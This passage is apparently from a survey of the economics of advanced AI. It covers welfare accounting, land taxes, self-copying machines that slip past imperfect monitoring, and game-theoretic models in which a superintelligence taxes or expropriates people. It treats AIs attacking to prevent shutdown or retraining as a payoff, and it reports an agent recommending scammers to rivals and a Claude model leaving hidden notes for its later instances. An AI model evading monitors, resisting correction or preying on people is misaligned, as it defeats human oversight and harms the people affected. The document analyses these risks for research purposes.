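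The electricity an AI uses raises the same problem. When a company pays the bill, the payment is a business cost. If the AI legally owned its earnings and paid the bill itself, a statistician might record the payment as consumption, and GDP would rise even though the AI's activity hadn't changed. Recording absorption avoids the problem. On the farm, the workers absorb 40 and the owner absorbs 60 under either legal system.

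Korinek tried this with the US national accounts for 2018. He counted consumption (68 per cent of GDP) as human absorption, investment (18 per cent) as machine absorption, and government spending (17 per cent) as shared between the two. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because the country imported more than it exported. The division is rough. Investment includes housing, which people use, and leaves out most of what AI absorbs, because firms record that as a running cost.

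A modeller interested only in human incomes could treat AIs as foreigners. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) observes that it makes no difference to a country's people whether foreign nationals or autonomous AIs receive the gains. Statisticians already separate what a country produces from what its residents earn, and could extend this method to AI.

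How much an AI's consumption is worth is a moral question. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* represents the answer with a number, λ, in its formula for welfare:

Welfare each year = value of human consumption + λ × value of what AIs absorb

AIs that absorb resources without serving people are parasites if λ is 0. If λ is 1, AIs are humanity's successors, and their absorption counts as much as human consumption. Human consumption could then fall to zero without reducing welfare, provided the AIs gained enough.

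The formula is clear about the choice, but the quantity it multiplies by λ is an odd one. It is the AI work that nobody has verified and that has drifted from what people intended:

Misdirected work = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share verified) × total AI work

For 100 units of AI work, this comes to 4 units if alignment is 0.9 and 60 per cent of the work is verified, and 40 units if alignment is 0.5 and 20 per cent is verified. One of the paper's examples is software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. Such software benefits nobody, including the AI that wrote it, so it should count as waste whatever the value of λ. A modeller needs separate entries for output that AIs waste and output that they use for their own ends. Only the second could matter morally, and only if AIs have interests of their own.

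### Keeping a share for people

Scarcity of fixed factors endangers people in the model, so Korinek offers three policies to address it. Governments could pay everyone a regular subsistence income, which would cost less if technology made necessities cheaper. They could steer technological progress. Or they could create a "human reservation" by giving people restricted property rights, for instance to land they could not sell. In the illustration, a reservation of 50 units of land would feed 50 people even without trade, and a ban on selling it would protect people from their own impatience.

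Taxing land could achieve more. If a government took all the rent and paid it to people, the economy would reach the human maximum of 133 even if machines owned all the land. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend heavier taxes on fixed factors as labour income shrinks, because a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. They also suggest taxing radio spectrum, satellite orbits and rare earth deposits.

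They also model an AI that owns all the capital and spends some of its output on its own goals. The government can't tax this spending through wages or consumption, so it has to tax the AI's capital. Choosing the rate is like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. Suppose the AI has 1,000 units of capital, which grow to 1,250 over a year, and it spends 50 on its goals. A 4 per cent tax on the remaining 1,200 gives people 48 and leaves 1,152 to grow. A 20 per cent tax gives them 240 but leaves only 960, so the AI's capital shrinks. By the tenth year, the lower rate raises more revenue per year than the higher one.

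In the simplest version, the best rate is 1 minus the human discount factor, or about 4 per cent. It doesn't depend on the AI's goals or on how fast its capital grows. This result comes from the assumed preferences. If people are less willing to wait for future consumption, the rate in a similar example is about 11 per cent. Both versions assume that the AI pays.

Growiec and colleagues argue instead that once AI can do all the thinking, compute and robots will be the slowest-growing essential input, and nearly all income will go to their owners. They therefore favour giving everyone a share of that capital, or a basic income paid for by taxing it. These policies suit a period in which factories can't build chips and robots fast enough. If factories caught up, land and energy would become the scarce inputs, and Korinek's reservation would protect people better than shares in robot companies.

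### Machines that copy themselves too much

Owning the fixed factor protects people in Korinek's model. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) describe how people could end up with nothing while still owning that factor. In their model, people own the firms and the electricity supply, and can unplug any machine.

1. A firm consists of one machine and the electricity its owner buys for it. The total supply of electricity is fixed.
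2. The firm's output can be consumer goods or new machines. Machines last one period, so the economy has to keep replacing them.
3. People decide how much electricity the machine gets, but its AI decides how to divide the output.
4. The AI first makes a set number of machines, each carrying a copy of its own software. It turns any remaining output into consumer goods.

An aligned AI makes one copy to replace itself and leaves the rest for people. For example, let output be √(100 × machines), where 100 is the electricity supply.

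| Machines | Output | Output needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 49 | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 81 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

People do best with 25 machines, each of which makes one copy of itself and one consumer good. Suppose a copying error produces an AI that makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 consumer goods. If it gets as much electricity as the others, its descendants multiply by 1.1 each generation, while the aligned machines only replace themselves. As the number of machines grows, each one gets less electricity and can make less beyond its copies. In the last row, output has doubled, but all of it goes into replacing machines.

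Economists would normally expect prices to prevent this. The *first welfare theorem* states that, under certain conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. It holds even if everyone is selfish, because prices reward people for making what others want.

Ely and Szentes prove that prices can do the same for AI if buyers can see exactly what each machine's software does. Machines that copy themselves too much can then have a price of zero. A firm that owns one can't earn anything from its copies, so it gives the machine little electricity, and the line dies out. This result depends on the market setting those low prices. If all types sold for the same amount, firms would not care which they ran, and the self-copiers would spread.

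If buyers can't tell machines apart, all machines have to sell at the same price and receive the same amount of electricity. The price then no longer reflects whether a machine works for people, and in the only stable outcome, people consume nothing. Machines and electricity, which people still own, both end up with a price of zero because neither produces anything a person would buy.

Hadfield and Koh describe a milder way for prices to diverge from what people want, when AI agents shop on their behalf. If the agents' mistakes are random and independent, they cancel out in a large market. But if many agents favour the same marketplace, or a third party manipulates them all, prices will reflect the agents' errors as well as their users' wishes.

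### Why better monitoring doesn't save the market

Real buyers would know something about a machine's record. In the third case, buyers see a slightly inaccurate reading of how many copies a machine made. Ely and Szentes prove that zero human consumption remains the only stable outcome at any level of accuracy short of perfection.

Suppose readings can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies either way, and large errors are rarer than small ones. Aligned machines make one copy, so their readings never exceed 1.1. Buyers scrap all the copies of any machine with a reading above 1.1.

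| Copies made | Chance of escaping detection | Surviving copies per machine, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.05 | 87.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.01 | 99.5% | 1.005 |

Monitoring eliminates the first two types, but the third still spreads. Halving the possible error would eliminate the third type too, but not a machine that made 1.001 copies. As the excess gets smaller, the risk of detection shrinks faster than the advantage in copying, so a small enough excess always gives a net advantage.

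### What the result depends on

The proof works only if extreme errors in the readings are very rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch 5 per cent of the machines that make 1.01 copies, and the number of these machines would shrink by about 4 per cent per generation. An aligned economy could then survive. Many real measurement errors become rarer as they get larger, so the assumption is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't cover every kind of imperfect monitoring.

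Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading. If they kept records of family lines, they could average the readings from 400 related machines. In the example, this would cut the typical error from about 0.04 copies to 0.002, which is small enough to reveal an excess of 0.01. A line that grew would supply more readings and become easier to detect, unless the errors were all in the same direction or the AIs learned to fake the readings.

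The theorem identifies which outcomes can last but not how quickly the economy would reach them. With an advantage of 0.5 per cent per generation, one faulty machine among 10,000 would need roughly 1,900 generations for its descendants to match the rest in number. That is about 5,700 years if a generation takes three years, or about 36 years if it takes a week.

Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on an economics blog, welcomed the paper for finally putting such claims into a model, and proposed three changes to it. First, costs might rise as production grew, which could make it harder for machines capable of changing the world to keep multiplying. Second, faulty machines might grow at the expense of other machines rather than people. Third, people might offer machines better contracts, whereas in the model they can only destroy the faulty machines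 they detect. This last change would help only with AIs that respond to rewards, and the machines in the model just follow their code.

The model's most important assumption may be that each machine passes its own software to the next. People in the model can't edit that software or install a clean version. A company today can load every new machine from one master copy and check that the two match exactly, so a faulty machine doesn't pass on its faults. Ely and Szentes reply in effect that machines building machines is a simplified picture that also represents developers using AI to train new AI. Checking for an exact match doesn't help in that case, because the new model is supposed to be different. Developers who compared each model only with the one before could miss a drift of 1 per cent a generation, which would double the original excess in copying after 70 generations. Testing every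 model against the same fixed standard would give them a better chance of catching it.

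## Judging whether AIs would trade with humans, tax them or take from them

In Ely and Szentes's model, people can unplug any machine they own. Korinek's human reservation protects people only if nobody can move onto the land and stay there. Both depend on someone enforcing property rights, and Byrnes complains that economists seldom ask what happens when nobody enforces them. Students in introductory economics learn a proof that a selfish agent does better by trading than by living in isolation, but Byrnes replies that the agent sometimes does better still by killing people and taking their things.

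In the earlier example of chairs and tables, the AI gained two chairs a week by trading six for tables that it would have had to give up eight chairs to make. If it took the tables, it would gain all eight. *Predation*, taking resources instead of trading for them, therefore beats trade here whenever using force means giving up fewer than six chairs a week. The theorem of comparative advantage can't show whether the AI would trade or take, because it leaves out theft.

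Most economic models rule out predation by assuming that the state can and will protect property. But an AI might become stronger than the police and the army, or hide its thefts among millions of legitimate transactions. A government might also come to depend on an AI so heavily that officials choose to ignore its thefts.

### What fighting costs both sides

The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas modelled what happens without an enforcer. In their models, rivals divide their resources between producing things and fighting over what both sides have produced. In a simple version, each side's share of the output equals its share of the total fighting effort.

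Suppose people start with 150 units of resources and AIs with 50, and whatever the two sides don't spend on fighting becomes output. In equilibrium, each side spends 50 on fighting. That leaves 100 units of output, which they split equally. The AIs end up with as much as they started with, while people lose two thirds. Hirshleifer called this kind of result the "paradox of power". A poorer side can keep up with a richer rival because it gains more by fighting over the rival's output than by producing.

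Now suppose each side starts with 100 units, but one unit of AI fighting effort counts as much as 100 human units. The AIs spend 9 on fighting and people spend 91. Output is again 100, and the AIs take 91 of it. Even the AIs would have done better in peace, when each side would have kept 100. Both sides would prefer any peaceful division of the 200 units that gave the AIs more than 91 and people more than 9 to fighting. But if people disarm as part of the deal, the AIs can break it and take the rest. A lasting peace therefore requires terms that the stronger side still wants to keep after the weaker side has disarmed.

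### Theft that a government can punish

Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, looks for such terms in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. The AI in the model is a superintelligence, meaning its abilities far exceed those of the best humans, and it gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Thompson considers four situations, which use the following payoffs.

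| What happens | The AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys the zinc | E | Eₕ, their best result |
| The AI takes everything | S | −H |
| The AI takes part and leaves people a reason to keep producing | T | −h |
| Each later period, after the AI has taken everything | s | −f if they have fled to a rival AI, −H if they are trapped |
| People recover the zinc and punish the AI | −P | −C |
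| The AI leaves people alone | I | Iₕ if they produced a surplus, iₕ if they produced only what they need |

In the most hopeful situation, a government can still punish the AI with fines, limits on its electricity and compute, or loss of internet access. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade and trade to punishment (S > E > −P), so it buys the zinc if it expects people to punish theft. People will do so only if they lose less by punishing the theft than by leaving it unpunished (C < H). If they would lose 50 from a theft and 20 from punishing it, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 80 from punishing it, the AI steals.

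The AI obeys the law because buying is the cheapest way to get zinc, so this result doesn't require it to share any human values. However, people also have to notice the theft, and the comparison of C with H applies to each theft separately. An AI that took 10 units at a time would go unpunished if each punishment cost 20, even if its thefts added up to thousands. A government could punish a few small thefts at a loss to discourage the rest, but Thompson's game has only one round, so it can't show whether that would work.

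### Rival AIs that compete for people

In the next situation, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AIs control other territories. People can respond to theft by moving some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The local AI can discourage this by *skimming*, which means taking only part of what they produce.

Thompson assumes that if the AI takes everything even once, people flee and never return. The AI's payoffs rank S > T > s > E. Paying for zinc (E) comes last, so this AI never trades, and people can hope at best for moderate theft. The AI's choice depends on its discount factor, δ.

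1. If the AI skims for ever, it gets T now, δT next period, δ²T after that, and so on. The total is T / (1 − δ).
2. If it takes everything, it gets S now and s in every later period. The total is S + δs / (1 − δ).
3. It skims if T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ).
4. Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is the extra zinc the AI gets today by taking everything. The left-hand side is the drop in its income from S to s, discounted by one period. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the condition is 8δ ≥ 4, so δ must be at least 0.5. For an AI with a δ of 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and taking everything is worth 28, so it skims.

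How well the threat to leave protects people depends on where they can go. They can take machinery and skills with them, but not a zinc deposit. The rival AI they move to must also steal less than the local one would. Thompson suggests that it might want less zinc, be kinder, or have a comparative advantage in stealing, but if AIs have similar goals, there might be no such rival. AIs could also collude to keep people where they are.

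Competition among AIs may not last, either. Growiec and Prettner expect small differences in intelligence between rival AIs to compound as the smarter ones run on more computers and improve themselves, so one AI may eventually dominate. They add that a long balance of power among competing AIs would also be bad for human control and access to resources. If they are right, the third situation matters more than the second.

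### One dominant AI

Here people face a single AI and have nowhere else to go. Thompson borrows from the political economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler who can rob the same people every year has an "encompassing interest" in their prosperity. The AI can tax people, which in this model means taking a share of their output and giving nothing back. If it takes everything, people have little reason to produce much zinc next year, so the AI's income falls to s. The payoffs rank as before, and the AI taxes people under the same condition, δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

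Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI may expect to lose control of its territory. If its δ would otherwise be 0.99 and it sees a 60 per cent chance that a newer AI will displace it within the year, it should value next year's zinc at 0.99 × 0.4, or about 40 per cent of today's. That is below the 50 per cent in the example, so it would take everything now.

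The same reasoning leads Thompson to criticise proposals to train AIs to care only about the short term. Researchers hope that such AIs would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown, but if one gained power anyway, it would have less reason to spare people. This is a real drawback, but developers have to weigh it against the chance that the training prevents the AI from gaining power at all.

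Taxation could be mild or severe. A patient AI might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people who expect to keep more will produce more. It might also enslave people. Thompson argues that the formula would still apply in that case, and that the AI would pay for healthcare and education whenever they raised output enough. By the same logic, it would have no reason to spend anything on people who were too old or ill to work.

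### When people are no longer worth keeping

The payoff s determines how far this optimism extends. Thompson takes s to be what the AI can take from people who have lost the will or the means to produce. But an AI that has seized the mines could also run them itself, so s should include everything the AI can get from the mines afterwards, whoever works them. The table keeps S at 10 and T at 6.

| What the AI gets each period after taking everything (s) | Lowest δ at which it taxes people instead |
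|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 5.9 | 0.98 |
| 7 | None |

If the AI can run the mines itself and get 7, taking everything gives it 10 now and 7 in each later period, while taxing people gives it only 6 each period, so it takes everything, however patient it is. Thompson excludes this case by assuming that T is greater than s, meaning that the AI always collects more from people than it could get without them. Under that assumption, a patient enough AI will choose taxation.

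The payoff s could again reach 7 even if the AI were no better at mining than people are. Suppose it could still take only 2 units of zinc from people it had robbed, but the land and energy they use to stay alive would be worth another 5 to it. The horse in the ploughing example was displaced in the same way, because its upkeep cost more than its work was worth.

Being more patient can even make an AI more likely to replace people. Suppose the AI can spend 20 units on robots that take over the mines and yield 7 units in every later period. Seizing the mines and building the robots gives it 10 − 20 now, followed by 7 a period. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values this at 53 and taxation at 60, so it keeps taxing people. With a δ of 0.99, the values are 683 and 600, so it replaces them. In this example, people are safe only if the AI's discount factor lies between 0.5 and about 0.94. Below that range,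 the AI robs them because it gives too little weight to future taxes, and above it, the AI replaces them because it gives enough weight to the robots' future output to justify building them.

Thompson appeals to comparative advantage to defend the assumption that people stay useful. Even if the AI mines zinc better than people do, its processing power may be more valuable in interstellar engineering or the design of tiny machines. The AI would then do better to leave the mining to people and tax them.

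That defence depends on the price of compute, as Smith's argument about wages did. Suppose the mines would yield 12 units a period under the AI's management, before the cost of compute. If the AI can't get more compute and what it has could earn 10 elsewhere, s is 12 − 10, or 2, and Thompson's original result stands. If the AI can add the compute for 5, s is 7 and people lose their protection. They keep it only if the compute costs more than 6 and the AI is patient. Comparative advantage also helps people less here than in a market, because it gives the AI something to tax but nobody has to pay them a wage.

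### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last situation, a very strong AI gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many others are competing for the same zinc. People can still protect themselves by not producing anything worth taking, since the AI can't steal zinc they haven't produced yet. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

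People move first. If they produce a surplus, the AI takes it all. If they produce only what they need, the AI can steal that small amount, ignore them or pay in advance for zinc that they will deliver later. The payoffs now rank S > E > I > s, so the AI would rather ignore people than rob them of next to nothing, but it would rather trade than ignore them. It has to wait for the zinc, so trade is worth βE to it, where β is its discount factor over the waiting time. It pays in advance if βE ≥ I, or:

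β ≥ I / E

If E is 8 and I is 6, β must be at least 0.75. If the AI finds better things to do and I rises to 7.6, β must be at least 0.95. Once I exceeds 8, even the most patient AI won't pay. As in the other cases, people do worse as the AI's alternatives improve. Thompson also makes trade worth more to the AI here than the leftovers from theft, though it was worth less in the two previous situations.

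When the AI doesn't pay, people in the model live at subsistence level and the AI leaves them alone. This requires that the AI has no use for the land they farm and is unwilling or unable to threaten them, since an AI that could take everything people own could presumably order them to produce more. The AI could also take back its advance along with the zinc, unless people had already consumed the advance.

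An AI might instead need nothing from people and harm them only as a side effect, for example by polluting. Thompson suggests that people could then pay it to stop. This seems the weakest of the proposals, because such an AI would be hard to bribe.

### Rights that could make peace pay

Few AIs in the near future will be too strong for anyone to resist, and people might be able to shape AIs' incentives before AIs become that strong. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving capable AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can already do. They base this proposal on human safety and don't claim that AIs are conscious or deserve the rights.

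Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider misaligned AIs of "moderate" power, which people can't reliably control but which could lose a war against them. Today an AI is its owner's property. If it shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the law will support that decision. The AI can pursue its own goals only if it prevents its replacement. "Attack" therefore includes people shutting an AI down or retraining it, as well as anything an AI might do to disempower people.

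| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A treaty not to attack doesn't help either, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

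Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough, although it would work with the payoffs in the table. People could keep AIs working for human goals but treat them well enough to give them 1,500, leaving 3,500 for themselves. The AIs would prefer that to the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and people would prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough to share, since the AIs would need at least 1,000 and people at least 3,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw a right that reduced their payoff every year.

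Trade increases the total that the two sides can share. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and a court could enforce a contract of that size. Salib and Goldstein assume that each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking a peaceful partner.

This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Discounting future gains can make any number of exchanges insufficient, although Salib and Goldstein say that it would, in general, just increase the number required. If a gain delayed by one exchange keeps a fraction δ of its value, trading for ever is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides traded once a year, an AI that valued next year's gains at 99.9 per cent of today's would still attack. If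 they traded every day, the threshold would be about 0.80 a year, which is much easier to meet. The proposal therefore works better when trade is frequent, and each exchange has to be worth a reasonable amount compared with what an attacker could seize.

Even a patient AI needs to trust people not to attack. Once trade is worth more than attack, the game becomes a *stag hunt*, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will, and to attack if the other will. Suppose attacking a trading partner gives the attacker 5,000 and the victim nothing, as before. If trade is worth 5,001, a chance of just over one in 1,000 that people will attack is enough to make the AI attack first. If trade is worth 10,000, the AI keeps trading unless that chance exceeds about 83 per cent.

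Salib and Goldstein think the law could provide some of this trust. If people granted AIs rights while the AIs were still weak, they would be giving up labour they could have had for free, which would make their peaceful intentions more believable. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence supports the general idea that trade discourages violence, but neither side in these cases could copy itself or expect to do all the other's work, as AIs might.

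### What could end the peace

The authors raise one of the most serious objections to their own proposal to give AIs rights. A moderately powerful AI could use its income to buy computing power, weapons or political influence until people no longer threatened it and it no longer needed to trade with them. Rights would then have delayed a war from a time when people might have won to a time when they were certain to lose.

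This could undermine cooperation long before the AI became so strong. Salib and Goldstein note that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed end. If both sides knew which exchange would be the last, each would attack then, since a payoff of 5,000 is larger than one of 3. Expecting that, each would attack one exchange earlier, and so on back to the beginning. It helps that nobody will know exactly when human work will stop being useful to AIs, but people who saw that point coming might strike while they still could. Salib and Goldstein list the First World War among the conflicts that fear of a rising power arguably caused, and Britain and Germany had traded heavily with each other before it.

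The terms of peace would also change as AIs grew stronger. In an illustration from the article, war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 per cent from war, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each side more than that. If AIs had a 95 per cent chance of winning and war destroyed only 2 per cent, they could expect about 93 per cent from war. A peaceful split would still be possible, but it would leave people with at most about 7 per cent.

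To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they would have no right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI gain power, even if it had done no harm yet. People could also prepare to respond to an AI attack by crippling advanced chip production, which would hurt AIs more than people. These duties make the proposal more plausible, but they bring back the problem from Thompson's first case. Someone has to notice each violation and be able to punish it without losing too much themselves, and this gets harder as AIs get stronger.

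The proposal also depends on humans being useful to AIs. Salib and Goldstein adopt Smith's argument about scarce compute and suggest that AIs short of chips might hire people to maintain their servers. If energy were the scarce resource instead, they accept that an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But such an AI might also end the chip shortage, and then it would no longer have that reason to hire people.

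AIs could gain control of most resources without breaking any law. In the online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AGIs with property rights would soon own everything. The authors replied that this depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing something, and mentioned that slow, labour-intensive services tend to take a growing share of spending as other goods become cheap. That might support wages, but patient AIs could still end up with nearly all the wealth by saving more than people do, as in the earlier example.

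Developers may have little reason to cooperate, since a company that spent heavily to train an AI would lose its claim to whatever the AI earned for itself. In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib discusses whether companies could make such AIs profitably. A company might have the AI repay its training costs, like a student loan, but the repayments would reduce what the AI gained from peace.

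How much these objections matter depends on what would happen without the rights. Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights are more likely to reduce the danger than increase it, largely because conflict with a moderately powerful AI is almost certain without them in their model. They acknowledge that under some other payoffs, peace could survive without new rights. If developers could keep such AIs under control, or governments could stop companies from building them, people could avoid war without giving AIs the resources and independence that come with the rights.

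## Modelling preferences, copies and contracts among AI agents

Salib and Goldstein want AIs to make contracts for themselves, but the agents in use in 2026 mostly make contracts for somebody else, as Luna does for Andon Labs. Economists modelling a human shopper can assume that she knows what she wants, that there is only one of her, and that a court can find her if she doesn't pay, but they can't safely assume any of this about a shopping agent.

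### Whose preferences the agent acts on

Almost all contracts are *incomplete*, meaning they don't settle what to do in every situation that might arise. If the right way to carry out an instruction depended on just 20 yes-or-no facts, a complete contract would have to cover about a million (2²⁰) combinations. A human buyer whose boss says "get oak as cheaply as you can" knows not to buy stolen oak, because shared norms and the law fill the gap.

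Hadfield and Koh liken training an AI to writing an incomplete contract, because an AI may not fill the gaps as an employee would. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a language model to write code with security holes. The model then also suggested that a user with marriage troubles hire an assassin.

Business goals leave similar gaps. Andon Labs also tests agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market where they often ask one another for help. A comment beneath *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* quotes an account of a 2026 round in which other agents asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recommend good suppliers, and it gave them scammers' contact details. If its goal was to beat its rivals, it is hard to say whether it departed from its instructions or followed them too well. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI agents had leaked ChatGPT users' images, which is a clearer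 case of departing from instructions.

An agent can also do exactly what its operator wants and still harm others. Korinek distinguishes *direct alignment*, in which an AI accomplishes its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it serves society's. A recommendation system that keeps people watching but polarises them has only direct alignment. Better engineering can improve direct alignment, but social alignment requires better institutions. A modeller therefore writes the agent's objective as the operator's goal plus some error, and has to account separately for the effects on everyone else.

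### Mistakes that many buyers share

The effect of these errors on prices depends on whether different agents make the same ones. In a simple example, 1,000 people each buy a bag of coffee through an AI agent. Half prefer Red and half prefer Blue. Growers supply more of each coffee only at a higher price. The price in dollars equals the number of bags of that coffee sold, divided by 100.

| | Red sold | Price of Red | Blue sold | Price of Blue | People with the wrong coffee |
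|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 500 | $5 | 500 | $5 | 0 |
| Independent mistakes | 500 | $5 | 500 | $5 | 100 |
| Shared mistakes | 600 | $6 | 400 | $4 | 100 |

If the agents' mistakes are independent, 50 people who wanted Red get Blue and 50 who wanted Blue get Red. Prices don't change, so growers still plant what people want. If the agents share a mistake and all lean towards Red, 100 people who wanted Blue get Red. The number of disappointed customers is the same, but people who wanted Red pay $1 more, and growers have a reason to plant more Red.

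Shared errors can sometimes benefit buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which the gap between what agents choose and what their users want can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes. Small errors can also do great damage without affecting any price. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for a partner on people's behalf. If enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by having an imperfect clone search infinitely many.

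### Preferences that a more capable system can change

Economists usually take people's preferences as given and ask how well the economy satisfies them. Kulveit doubts that this will work when AI systems understand the world much better than people do, and compares those people to a five-year-old. The child has real preferences, but her parents can usually change them, sometimes through coercion or manipulation but often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. She will probably also pick up their religion and feelings about their country.

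When an AI agent can change people's preferences, a measure of their welfare depends on which preferences it uses. Suppose a woman values an evening class at $50 and a video game at $20. Each costs $30, and she has time for only one. She would choose the class and gain $20. But an AI companion that earns commission on games talks to her until she values the game at $60, and she buys it. By her new preferences she gains $30, and by her old ones she loses $10. A model that uses people's preferences at the time of purchase will count this as a $10 improvement over the class, although by her original preferences she is $30 worse off.

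Judging the outcome by a person's old preferences isn't always right either, since a good music teacher also changes what a pupil wants. A modeller can at least report the results under both the old and the new preferences. The model should also include persuasion among the things an AI can spend resources on. If an AI companion earns $5 on each game it sells and an evening's conversation costs it a cent, it has a strong incentive to keep talking.

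The law already protects children from some kinds of influence, and Kulveit suggests that adults may need similar protection from AI. Economists could then no longer assume that adults are the best judges of their own interests. Kulveit invites them to imagine a macroeconomics of people aged ten and under. A reader replied that liberal societies already have some paternalistic rules, often about addiction, and could stay liberal with stronger protections.

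The comparison with parents may be too optimistic. Most parents love their children and spend a lot of money on what the children want, so the children influence their parents too. A companion that works for commission may have no such concern for its user.

### Counting agents that can be copied

Market models also assume that someone can count the participants. Kulveit points out that AGI systems could be copied, merged, or *forked* into versions that develop separately, and that nobody has settled where one ends and another begins. If a company runs 1,000 copies of one AI model, 100 for each of ten competing clients, the right number of agents could be 1, 10 or 1,000, depending on the question.

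| What the economist wants to know | What to count | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| How much work gets done, or how much electricity it takes | Running copies | 1,000 |
| How hard the clients compete | Parties with separate goals | 10 |
| How likely everything is to fail at once | Different AI models | 1 |

The last row matters because copies share their faults. If 100 firms use 100 unrelated trading programs, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error on any day, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If all the firms use copies of one program, the average is still one failure a day, but all 100 fail together on one day in a hundred. Hadfield and Koh cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as a precedent for such shared mistakes. It wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made it worse.

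When copies run one after another, it is also unclear whether to count them as one agent or several. In safety tests in 2025, a Claude model that expected to lose its memory tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself. An economist might do better to model those instances as one forgetful agent than as a series of unrelated agents.

Whether agents trade in a model can depend on how the modeller counts them. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, study agents that spend money on their own products or on each other's. They allow all the AI agents that one technology company controls to count as a single "big" agent. In a simple case, two agents start with half a dollar each. A dollar gives its spender 1 unit of benefit if spent on its own products and 1.5 if spent on the other agent's. If both buy from each other, each gets 0.75 a round.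 If neither does, each gets 0.5. If only one buys, the other ends up with all the money and gets 1 a round, while the buyer gets nothing. Each therefore does better by refusing to buy, whatever the other does.

If one company owns both and the modeller counts them as a single agent, that agent picks the larger total, 1.5 over 1, and the trade goes ahead. Cai and colleagues prove that separate agents will buy from each other only if doing so at least doubles the benefit of a dollar. They also find equilibria in which very powerful AIs provide nothing to weaker agents. Both results depend on fixed prices, whereas a real seller with no customers would probably lower its price.

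### Cooperation between programs that read each other

The two agents are in a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's humans and AIs. Separate owners might escape it if each could read the other agent's program before play. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proposes that both sides submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The table uses the dilemma's traditional payoffs and lists your points first.

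| Your program | Other side always cooperates | Other side always defects | Other side uses the matching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Always defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Matching program | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both sides submit the matching program, the texts are identical and each gets 3. If you change yours in any way, the texts differ, the other program defects, and you get at most 1. Neither side gains by changing its program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a *program equilibrium*. The two sides can cooperate this way even if they meet only once, provided the computer runs the programs they submit.

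Cooperation is only one possible equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and programs that read each other's code can enforce some very unequal deals. Suppose both programs specify that A will cooperate 40 per cent of the time and B always, and that each will defect if the other's text differs from its own. A then gets 4.2 points on average and B gets 1.2. B accepts because if it changed its program, A would defect and B would get at most 1. Tennenholtz proves that the same method can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it.

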